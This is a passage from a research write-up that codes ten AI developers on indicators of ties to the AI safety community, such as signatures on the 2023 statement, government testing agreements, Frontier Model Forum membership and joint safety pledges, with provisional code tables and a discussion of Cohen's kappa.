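Other public statements can help to check whether the 2023 list reflects a lasting pattern. In October 2025, scientists, celebrities, politicians and faith leaders called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists six signers from Anthropic, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI, none of them company leaders. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had no signers. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed.

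A coder who counted only chief executives would therefore get nearly opposite results from the two statements. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis called preventing extinction a global priority in 2023, but they did not support a ban on superintelligence, which their companies were trying to build. Zhang's signature, together with Jie Tang's on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, suggests that Zhipu was missing from the 2023 list more because of timing or a lack of contact than because of indifference. Zhipu's leaders may also have had less to lose from a ban if they expected American companies to reach superintelligence first.

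*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, called for the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. More than 1,200 employees had signed within a day or so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of all signers are anonymous, so a coder can't follow them to new jobs.

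The Decoder reported that the leaders who signed included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also names Microsoft and Mistral among the signers' employers. Mowshowitz remarked that xAI was conspicuously missing. This roughly matches the December 2026 codes based on the 2023 statement if each signature counts toward the signer's current employer, since Meta is then coded as having a tie and xAI is not.

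The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did not speak for their employers. Four days before the statement appeared, Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had joined a letter supporting open AI models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A coder should record company signatures separately from personal ones and put later statements in separate columns, because adding whichever statement makes a developer look more closely tied to the safety community would let the coder choose the result.

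### Provisional codes

"Tied" means a current executive or co-founder signed the 2023 statement, wherever they worked at the time. "None found" means no such signatory is known.

| Developer | 31 December 2024 | December 2026 | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tied | Tied | High | Dario Amodei and several other founders signed |
| OpenAI | Tied | Tied | High | Altman and Zaremba signed; three other leaders have left |
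| Google | Tied | Tied | High | Hassabis and Legg signed |
| Microsoft | Tied | Tied | High | Scott and Horvitz signed; Suleyman joined in 2024 |
| Meta | None found | Tied | Medium | Song signed as a professor and joined in June 2026 |
| xAI | Tied | None found | Medium | Babuschkin has left, and Wu reportedly has too |
| Amazon | None found | None found | Medium | No names on the list; later hires need a check |
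| Mistral | None found | None found | Low | The company was about a month old at the release |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | Low | The company did not yet exist at the release |
| Zhipu | None found | None found | Medium | Its founder and chief executive signed other statements in 2025 |

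## Reading testing agreements with government safety institutes

Companies themselves sign testing agreements, so a coder doesn't have to identify each signer's employer, as they do for the 2023 statement. But the agreements are with a government, and a company may sign because it trusts the testers, wants government contracts, or is under pressure from officials. Two of the ten developers had an agreement with the US institute at the end of 2024, and five had one by December 2026. Whether the developers' ties to the safety community also grew depends on who ran the institute and why the companies signed.

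### What an agreement provides

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024. These allowed the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

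Early access gives testers the most influence, because the company can still change or delay the model. If testers find after release that a model helps people break into computer systems, the company can add a filter, but some customers will already have used the model without one.

Developers also frequently give the institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). If a safeguard makes a model refuse to explain how to produce a nerve agent, a tester learns that the safeguard works, but not how much the model could help someone who got around it. Companies rarely let outsiders use models without these safeguards, so providing one shows considerable trust.

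Much of what happens under an agreement is secret. NIST's announcements name the companies but not the models, and give no minimum testing time. The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, so the public may never see some of the results. NIST reported that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. If they all took place after the first agreements, that is about two a month over 20 months. NIST did not break the total down by company, so one developer could account for most of it.

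Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the 2024 agreements were also not legally binding. A company could sign and then hand over very little without outsiders noticing. The coder should therefore record the signature separately from any test known to have followed it.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also said the center would keep AI systems secure. Testing remained part of the center's work. SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, listed voluntary agreements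 with AI developers and evaluators among the center's new tasks.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to MeriTalk, those earlier agreements were the 2024 ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST did not describe the changes, so Anthropic and OpenAI get a "yes" at both coding dates even though the terms may have changed a good deal.

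The center's name changed again after Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The U.S. Department of Commerce began to update its communications, and the center's own page now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A search for only one of the three names will miss some records. Below, "CAISI" means the center at any time after June 2025.

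### Meta and Amazon

In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, according to a New York Times report based on accounts from four people and summarized in Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed. Stanciuc noted in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) that the pressure came by email and that Meta had not publicly confirmed the emails' contents. In *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (2026), Kuo described tense negotiations between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department.

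Meta may have been close to signing a testing agreement. The headline of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, probably quotes the company's reply, but no later report of a signature is known. In September Meta joined a White House accord on safety controls, which is a separate pledge, not a testing agreement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the accord's six signers. Meta's code for December 2026 is therefore "none known", which allows for an agreement that neither side has announced.

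Amazon is harder to code. If Meta was the last major US developer without an agreement, Amazon must either have signed quietly or not have counted as a major developer. The second seems likelier, since the accounts of the Times report that list Meta's rivals leave Amazon out. In September Amazon publicly called for AI testing, according to the headline of Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). A company can support testing without giving a government its unreleased models, so Amazon is also coded "none known", with low confidence.

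### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The reviews that officials wanted from Meta came under an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order invites developers to give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and then to the public.

The order also required officials to develop tests of how well models can hack. A White House official said they finished this framework by its early August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The government had planned to show a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*). The framework was still not public on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing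 AI models remains hidden*.

Under the order, a small group of national-security officials builds a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for advanced hacking ability. Models that pass a classified threshold become "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The article proposes that federally funded research centers, such as one run by MITRE, act as independent assessors, but it gives no role to safety non-profits such as METR or Apollo.

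A coder should not treat participation in the framework as an agreement with a safety institute, because the security agencies lead it and it covers hacking but not biological or chemical weapons. Participation would also be hard to code while the framework's text is secret. Meta was on the guest list for a meeting in August, but that doesn't show that it later submitted a model.

### Agreements and access in Britain

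The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tested models from companies that had no publicly announced agreement with it. In late 2024, the UK and US institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies had signed agreements with the US institute that August, and NIST said at the time that it would work closely with the UK institute on feedback to the companies. Those agreements may have helped the UK institute get access.

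The UK government later signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. These mention work with the institute but also cover other matters, such as the use of AI in public services. A coder who counts every memorandum as a testing agreement would therefore credit companies for work unrelated to testing, while requiring a document that deals only with testing might exclude a company that regularly shares unreleased models.

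The UK columns need separate codes for access and for a signed memorandum. The coder should also count a joint test as one tie, since a single visit to a company can produce a report with both institutes' names on it.

### Who staffed the institutes

In 2024 some of the institutes' senior staff came from the safety community. That April, the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center as head of AI safety at the US institute. The UK institute had Jade Leung, Shevlane's co-author, and its research director, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

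Christiano had also been a researcher at OpenAI and a trustee of Anthropic, the two companies that signed agreements in 2024. Those relationships may have contributed to the agreements. If they did, a coder who counts Anthropic's trustee and its agreement as two ties is partly counting Christiano twice. But both companies also had some of the most capable models, so any government institute would probably have approached them first.

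The government influenced the US institute from the start, so the institute was never simply part of the AI safety community. Elizabeth Kelly, its director in 2024, came from the White House's economic policy staff. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to its creation, and NIST said the tests would build on that order and on voluntary commitments companies had made to the administration.

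By 2026, most public evidence about the American side pointed to a focus on national security. Chris Fall, the new director, described CAISI's work as measuring AI and its national-security implications. Evaluators from across government could take part in the tests and gave feedback through a task force of experts on AI and national security. In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the center's independence (carried by PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

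This evidence describes the center's leaders and purposes better than its technical staff. Some testers from 2024 may still work there, and a new director doesn't change what they know or whom they call for advice. A list of the technical staff and their previous employers at each coding date would be much better evidence. The UK institute appears to have kept closer links to the safety community, since MATS still names it as an employer of its alumni.

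### Whether an agreement is still a tie

If signing an agreement no longer indicated closeness to the safety community, companies with few other ties to it should have become about as likely to sign as companies with many. The staff codes allow a rough check of this for six large American companies.

| Staff code | Had a US agreement, end of 2024 | Had a US agreement, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
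| Tied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Probably weak (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon) | 0 of 3 (0%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Gap | 67 points | 67 points |

The gap is the same at both dates, so the data on these six companies show no weakening of the link between agreements and staff ties. This is only weak evidence that the link has held, because an unannounced agreement with Meta would cut the second gap to 33 points. The pattern also has an explanation that does not involve the safety community. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and governments most want to test those.

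xAI, which the table leaves out because its staff code is unclear, fits the theory of closeness badly. It had no US agreement at the end of 2024, when two of its co-founders had signed the 2023 statement and Dan Hendrycks was probably still an adviser. It signed in May 2026, after SpaceX had bought it and Igor Babuschkin had left. Its agreement therefore arrived as its known ties to the community were weakening.

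Pressure is a more obvious explanation for any agreement signed from June 2026, when the administration began restricting the release of models by both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that watched this might decide that voluntary testing was easier than a fight over every release. The restrictions came too late to explain why Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May. But MeriTalk noted at the time that the Pentagon had recently made deals with major technology companies, and that Anthropic was already discussing the hacking abilities of its Mythos model with officials. The three companies could have signed to win government work, or because they expected stricter oversight.

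These agreements can still reasonably be counted as ties. Giving testers a model without safeguards resembles confiding, which is part of Granovetter's definition. The company's researchers also meet professional testers, learn their methods and may later hire them. Signing still reflects a choice, because the agreements remained voluntary enough for Meta to go without one for at least seven weeks after its rivals had signed.

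Those arguments show that a company has a tie to a government institute, which counts as a tie to the safety community only under the broad definition. Under the narrow definition, an agreement may still lead to a tie if the testers came from alignment non-profits.

It seems best to record agreements for all ten developers but to use them only in the check based on the broad definition. An American agreement from 2024 is moderate evidence of closeness to the community, because Christiano led the institute's safety work and had links to both signers. One from 2026 is weak evidence, because the government had its own strong reasons to want it. Another problem with both is that an agreement is itself partly a form of testing.

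### Tests that need no agreement

A safety institute can also test a model without its developer's help. When the Commerce Department created CAISI, it said the center would look for vulnerabilities and threats in systems developed "in the U.S. and abroad", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models and rated them below American models on performance and security. DeepSeek had released the models for anyone to download, so CAISI did not need the company's permission.

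A tester who downloads a model can run it on private computers, repeat tests as often as necessary and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. But the tester can't examine it before release, ask the developer how it was trained or persuade the developer to delay the release. This kind of testing requires no contact with the developer, so DeepSeek's staff may have first learned about the evaluation from the news.

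An evaluation like this is not a tie, because it requires nothing of the developer. It is also not evidence that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities, because CAISI ran the tests. If a coder recorded it as an agreement, DeepSeek would look closer to the safety community than Amazon. The same mistake could affect Mistral and Zhipu, which also release models that anyone can download.

A developer can sign an agreement without having its models tested. Microsoft's agreement allows CAISI to examine its models, but NIST's total of 40 evaluations doesn't show whether any involved Microsoft. The coding sheet should record published evaluations in a separate column, with the date, the model and whether the developer cooperated.

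### Provisional codes

"Yes" means a signed testing agreement is public knowledge, and "none known" means no report of one is known. In the UK columns, "access" means the institute tested a model before release without a publicly announced agreement. "Memorandum" means a broader partnership that includes work with the institute, and "unchecked" means nobody has yet searched the British records for this coding. The last two columns show "yes" for a testing agreement with either institute, and "unknown" where there is no known US agreement and the UK position is unchecked or depends on a memorandum.

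| Developer | US, end of 2024 | US, December 2026 | UK, end of 2024 | UK, December 2026 | Either, end of 2024 | Either, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Access | Memorandum | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Access | Memorandum | Yes | Yes |
| Google | None known | Yes | Unchecked | Memorandum | Unknown | Yes |
| Microsoft | None known | Yes | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unknown | Yes |
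| xAI | None known | Yes | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unknown | Yes |
| Meta | None known | None known | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | None known | None known | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | None known | None known | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | None known | None known | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zhipu | None known | None known | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unknown | Unknown |

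Confidence is high for the seven "yes" codes in the US columns, which come from NIST's own announcements, and low for all the UK codes. A search of British records could change the combined December 2026 code only for Meta, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu, because the other five already have a US agreement. Meta and Amazon are the most urgent to check, because one unannounced agreement with either institute would move that company out of the weakly tied group on this indicator.

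## Reading Frontier Model Forum membership and other joint company pledges

Six of the ten developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which links rival developers to each other. Membership is the easiest of the five indicators to code because the Forum publishes its member list, but it is less clear that joining brings a company closer to the safety community. The same doubt applies to the safety pledges that companies have signed together since 2024.

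### What the Forum does and who runs it

The Forum works mainly on severe risks, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced hacking. Much of its output is guidance for developers. Its *Publications* page lists briefs on good practice in safety evaluations (July 2024) and on types of biological safety test (December 2024). In November 2026 the Forum released a system for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. It combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.

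Members also share confidential information under a voluntary agreement from March 2025, which covers flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to steal the models, and dangerous capabilities they have found. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that all six members had joined. If Anthropic found that a new model could help someone make a toxin, it could warn Meta, which might then run the same test. A developer with few links to safety non-profits could therefore learn the non-profits' methods from a rival with many such links.

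Meserole answers to a board of company representatives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six of them. Four had policy or public-affairs titles, such as head of global affairs at Anthropic, and none had a title in alignment research. The founders also planned an Advisory Board, according to a copy of their July 2023 announcement on Longterm Wiki (2023). By September 2026, the Forum's account of its governance mentioned only the executive director and the operating board.

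Members' fees fund the Forum, which had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members split the 2025 total equally, each paid $500,000. That is a trivial amount for Google or Microsoft, so paying it is weak evidence of how seriously a company takes catastrophic risk.

### How a company joins

A company that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum writes to it, and the Forum then asks for evidence on the five points listed on its *Membership* page.

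The company must first show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, judged by ordinary benchmarks or by tests of high-risk capabilities. An applicant in December 2026 would need a model that beats those already in wide use in December 2025, so a company eight months behind the leaders could still qualify. The Forum chose this looser definition to let in more companies.

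A Frontier Model Forum member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. By February 2026 every member had published a safety framework that treats advanced hacking as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The publication requirement is close to the outcome that the comparison is meant to explain.

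Applicants must also show that they assess safety throughout a model's life and that a bad result may delay or suspend a release. The word "may" gives members wide discretion. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and it was still a member in June. The published criteria do not provide for rechecking members after they join.

The membership requirement most relevant to the safety community is support for outside research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. A company could meet it by giving METR access to an unreleased model, which would be a real tie to that community. It could perhaps also meet it by paying a consultancy and a university, without dealing with an alignment non-profit. A coder who could see the membership applications would learn more from how a company met this requirement than from the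 membership list.

Finally, members promise to take part in the Forum's workshops and to fund its work for at least three years.

### The six members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. Meserole named the same six companies on 4 June 2026, and the Forum has not announced any change since.

Meta's current position is slightly less certain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* quotes staff from the five other members but nobody from Meta. Meta may have become less active, or may not have supplied a quote. It probably hasn't left, because a three-year commitment made in May 2024 would run until May 2027.

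The three-year commitment also makes membership slow to reflect changes inside a company. Even if Meta's leaders had lost all interest in AI safety in 2025, Meta would still count as a member in December 2026. Staff moves and signatures show such changes sooner.

### A tie to the safety community or to other companies

Most of the evidence suggests that the Frontier Model Forum's members are tied to one another. Their employees sit on its board, their fees fund it, and they exchange confidential information under the sharing agreement. Its first executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, rather than an alignment organization. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum published statements in which senior executives of both companies welcomed the chance to work with "industry partners" but did not mention extinction or safety non-profits.

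The best evidence of a tie to the community is the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that began in late 2023. One of its four philanthropic backers is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, some of it for detecting deceptive behaviour in AI systems, a central worry of alignment researchers. A second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients.

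One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio that test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Another paid Nemesys Insights to write about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Both projects produce the kind of dangerous-capability test that the community wants developers to run. Whether they count as ties depends on the coder's list of organizations, and a narrow list of alignment non-profits would probably leave out both recipients.

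The fund also ties some members to the community more than others. The Frontier Model Forum lists its four founding companies as supporters of the fund, but not Amazon or Meta, so membership makes those two look closer to the community than the grants do. Both are also coded "probably weak" on staff ties.

Forum membership also brings some personal contact. The Forum has held meetings about every two months with biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies, and its panel at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 included Chris Painter of METR. An Amazon policy director who meets METR staff at such events can ask them for advice later, as Granovetter's work on acquaintances would suggest. But a conference panel is a very weak tie, and people at companies outside the Forum attend AI summits too.

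Forum membership is best treated as a tie to other developers that sometimes leads to contact with the safety community, so it belongs only in the check that uses the broad definition. A list of the Forum's staff and their former employers could change this judgement. If half the staff came from METR or Apollo, for example, a developer that worked with the Forum would be working with people from the safety community.

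### Why a developer might be outside

A developer may be missing from the Forum because it doesn't want to join, because it would fail the criteria, or because the members don't want it. The public can't tell which reason applies, since the Forum does not publish applications or refusals.

Meta's early absence from the Frontier Model Forum shows why non-membership is hard to interpret. The founders said at the launch that they welcomed other developers, but Meta stayed out and started a separate alliance with IBM. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were all missing from that alliance. Someone coding membership in early 2024 might have concluded that Meta had rejected the Forum, or that the founders had shut it out. But Meta joined within ten months of the Forum's launch, and none of the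 companies has explained the delay.

The four developers currently outside the Forum probably have different reasons for not being members. xAI can train strong models, but its failing grade from the Future of Life Institute suggests it might struggle to show a track record of safety. Elon Musk has also sued OpenAI and may not want to fund a body that OpenAI helped found. Mistral also got a failing grade, and it is unclear whether it has ever asked to join.

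DeepSeek would face an obstacle to joining the Forum even if it met every written requirement. Meserole cited accusations that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of American ones without permission, and called this practice a security threat. He also asked the government to clarify what export-control law lets companies tell each other. American members could hardly share their models' weaknesses with a Chinese rival under those conditions. Zhipu, whose leaders have signed two public appeals for limits on AI, probably faces the same obstacle. A Chinese developer's absence from the Forum is therefore mostly evidence about geopolitics.

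### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day after Amazon and Meta joined the Forum. Sixteen companies promised accountable governance and openness about their approach to safety. They also promised, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The UK government stressed that the group included Chinese and Emirati companies.

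Nine of the ten developers were among the 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organizations had agreed by February 2025. DeepSeek, the tenth developer, does not appear to be one of them. It was less than a year old at the time of the summit, so the organizers may never have asked it to join.

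### The White House accord and its deadlines

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, named them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Musk's signature counts for xAI because the accord concerns AI models.

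The accord asks developers to adopt four practices:

- internal controls that track what models can do in areas such as biology and stop them from launching cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to manage those controls
- an external auditor to check that the controls work
- an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports

Signing required little change from the companies, since they already followed several of these practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

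The safety community does not seem to have been behind the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reports that Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and then circulated a draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. Nobody has explained why, and it would be rash to treat this as opposition to safety work, since both companies belong to the Forum and signed the Seoul commitments.

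The original pledges had no penalties and no timeline. In early December the six companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, as Stan reported. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a public roadmap for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' findings.

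All of these deadlines fall after the second coding date. Once they pass, the choice of auditors will be worth recording. Meta would gain a direct tie to the safety community by hiring METR or Apollo, but it could also keep its promise by hiring an accounting firm, which would create no such tie.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled inside the Trump administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the original report by The Information,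 which relied on unnamed sources.

The three developers planning the authority hoped to launch it by early 2027, so no developer can count as a member yet. Still, these three are also the only developers coded as tied on the staff indicator and the only ones whose chief executives signed the 2023 statement. Closeness to the community might explain their involvement, but the leading companies also have the most to gain from writing the rules themselves.

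### When nearly everyone signs

A pledge helps the comparison only if some developers sign it and others don't. One way to measure this is to count the pairs of developers that it separates, meaning pairs in which one company has signed and the other hasn't. With n developers and k signers:

separated pairs = k × (n − k)

Ten developers make 45 pairs. The most that any yes-or-no indicator can separate is 25, when five sign and five don't.

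| Pledge or body | Signed or joined | Did not | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 4 | 24 of 45 (53%) |
| Seoul commitments | 9 | 1 | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| White House accord | 5 | 5 | 25 of 45 (56%) |
| Planned standards body (planners only) | 3 | 7 | 21 of 45 (47%) |

Sorting companies by whether they signed the Seoul commitments puts only DeepSeek in the weakly tied group. A group of one is useless for comparing rates of testing, because its rate can only be 0 or 100 percent. The governments wanted as many signers as they could get, and each company that agreed made the list less informative to researchers.

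Forum membership is still more informative than a signature at Seoul. Before Amazon and Meta joined, the developers formed 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one member and one non-member, and afterwards they formed 6 × 4 = 24. If xAI, Mistral and Zhipu also joined, the number would fall to nine, and membership would be just as uninformative as a Seoul signature.

The accord separates the most pairs of companies, but that doesn't necessarily make it a good indicator. It groups xAI with Anthropic and Microsoft with DeepSeek, and it may mostly measure relations with the White House. Scoring how well companies kept their promises would separate them better than signatures do, but several promises involve testing, so the score would include part of the outcome.

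### Provisional codes

The codes for this indicator come from the Forum columns. The other two columns are for comparison and should not add to a developer's score. The Seoul codes are the same at both dates, and the accord did not exist at the first date.

| Developer | Forum, 31 December 2024 | Forum, December 2026 | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Confidence in Forum codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
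| Anthropic | Member | Member | Signed | Signed | High |
| OpenAI | Member | Member | Signed | Signed | High |
| Google | Member | Member | Signed | Signed | High |
| Microsoft | Member | Member | Signed | Not signed | High |
| Meta | Member | Member | Signed | Signed | High, then medium |
| Amazon | Member | Member | Signed | Not signed | High |
| xAI | Not a member | Not a member | Signed | Signed | High |
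| Mistral | Not a member | Not a member | Signed | Not signed | High |
| DeepSeek | Not a member | Not a member | Not signed | Not signed | High |
| Zhipu | Not a member | Not a member | Signed | Not signed | High |

High confidence in a "not a member" code means only that the company is very likely not a member, and the reason may still be unknown. The Forum could settle Meta's second code by publishing a dated member list. It could also make the four "not a member" codes much more useful by disclosing which companies have ever applied.

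## Comparing which developers count as weakly tied under each indicator

Anthropic is the only one of the ten developers with a tie on all five indicators, and it had all five at both dates. OpenAI lacks a tie on all five only because its grant from Open Philanthropy ended in 2020. Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu have no known tie on any indicator. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI are harder to classify, because each is strongly or weakly tied depending on which indicator a researcher picks.

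The table reduces the earlier codes to two classes. A single entry applies to both dates. "Weak, then tied" means weakly tied at the end of 2024 and tied in December 2026. A question mark means low confidence, and "unknown" means the evidence is too thin or nobody has searched for it. Only a direct grant or shareholding that is still in place counts as a money tie. The agreement column covers only the US institute, because nobody has yet searched the British records for most of the developers.

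| Developer | Staff | Money | 2023 statement | US testing agreement | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tied | Tied | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| OpenAI | Tied | Weak | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| Google | Tied | Weak | Tied | Weak, then tied | Tied |
| Microsoft | Weak? | Weak | Tied | Weak, then tied | Tied |
| Meta | Weak? | Unknown | Weak, then tied | Weak, then weak? | Tied |
| Amazon | Weak? | Weak | Weak | Weak, then weak? | Tied |
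| xAI | Adviser only?, then unknown | Unknown | Tied, then weak | Weak, then tied | Weak |
| Mistral | Weak? | Unknown | Weak? | Weak | Weak |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Weak? | Weak | Weak |
| Zhipu | Unknown | Unknown | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Only the 2023 statement, the US agreements and the Forum are coded for all ten developers. The staff indicator is missing codes for three companies and the money indicator is missing codes for five, so neither can yet divide the whole sample.

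### The end of 2024

Each of the three complete indicators gives a different list of weakly tied developers for 31 December 2024:

| Indicator | Weakly tied | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement (executive or co-founder) | Meta, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu | 5 |
| Frontier Model Forum | xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu | 4 |
| US testing agreement | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu | 8 |

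Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu appear on both the statement list and the Forum list. The two lists name six companies in total, so the overlap is 50 percent. Two researchers using different lists could both report on "weakly tied developers" but have only half of those six companies in common.

An invented example shows how much the choice of indicator can matter. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all publish dangerous-capability tests and the other four developers don't. By Forum membership, all of the tied developers publish tests and none of the weakly tied ones do, a gap of 100 percentage points. By signatures, four of the five tied developers and two of the five weakly tied ones publish tests, a gap of 40 points. If instead xAI published tests and Meta and Amazon didn't, the gap would be 100 points by signatures and 42 by Forum membership.

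The US agreements have a different drawback. Only Anthropic and OpenAI count as tied under them, so the tied group's rate of testing can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. The agreements also class Google as weakly tied, along with DeepSeek, though few people who know the two companies would say they are equally close to the safety community.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two unrelated indicators will still match for some companies by luck, so the number of matches overstates how well they agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to compare two people who sort the same cases into categories, and it works equally well for two indicators:

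κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of companies on which the indicators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative if they agree less often.

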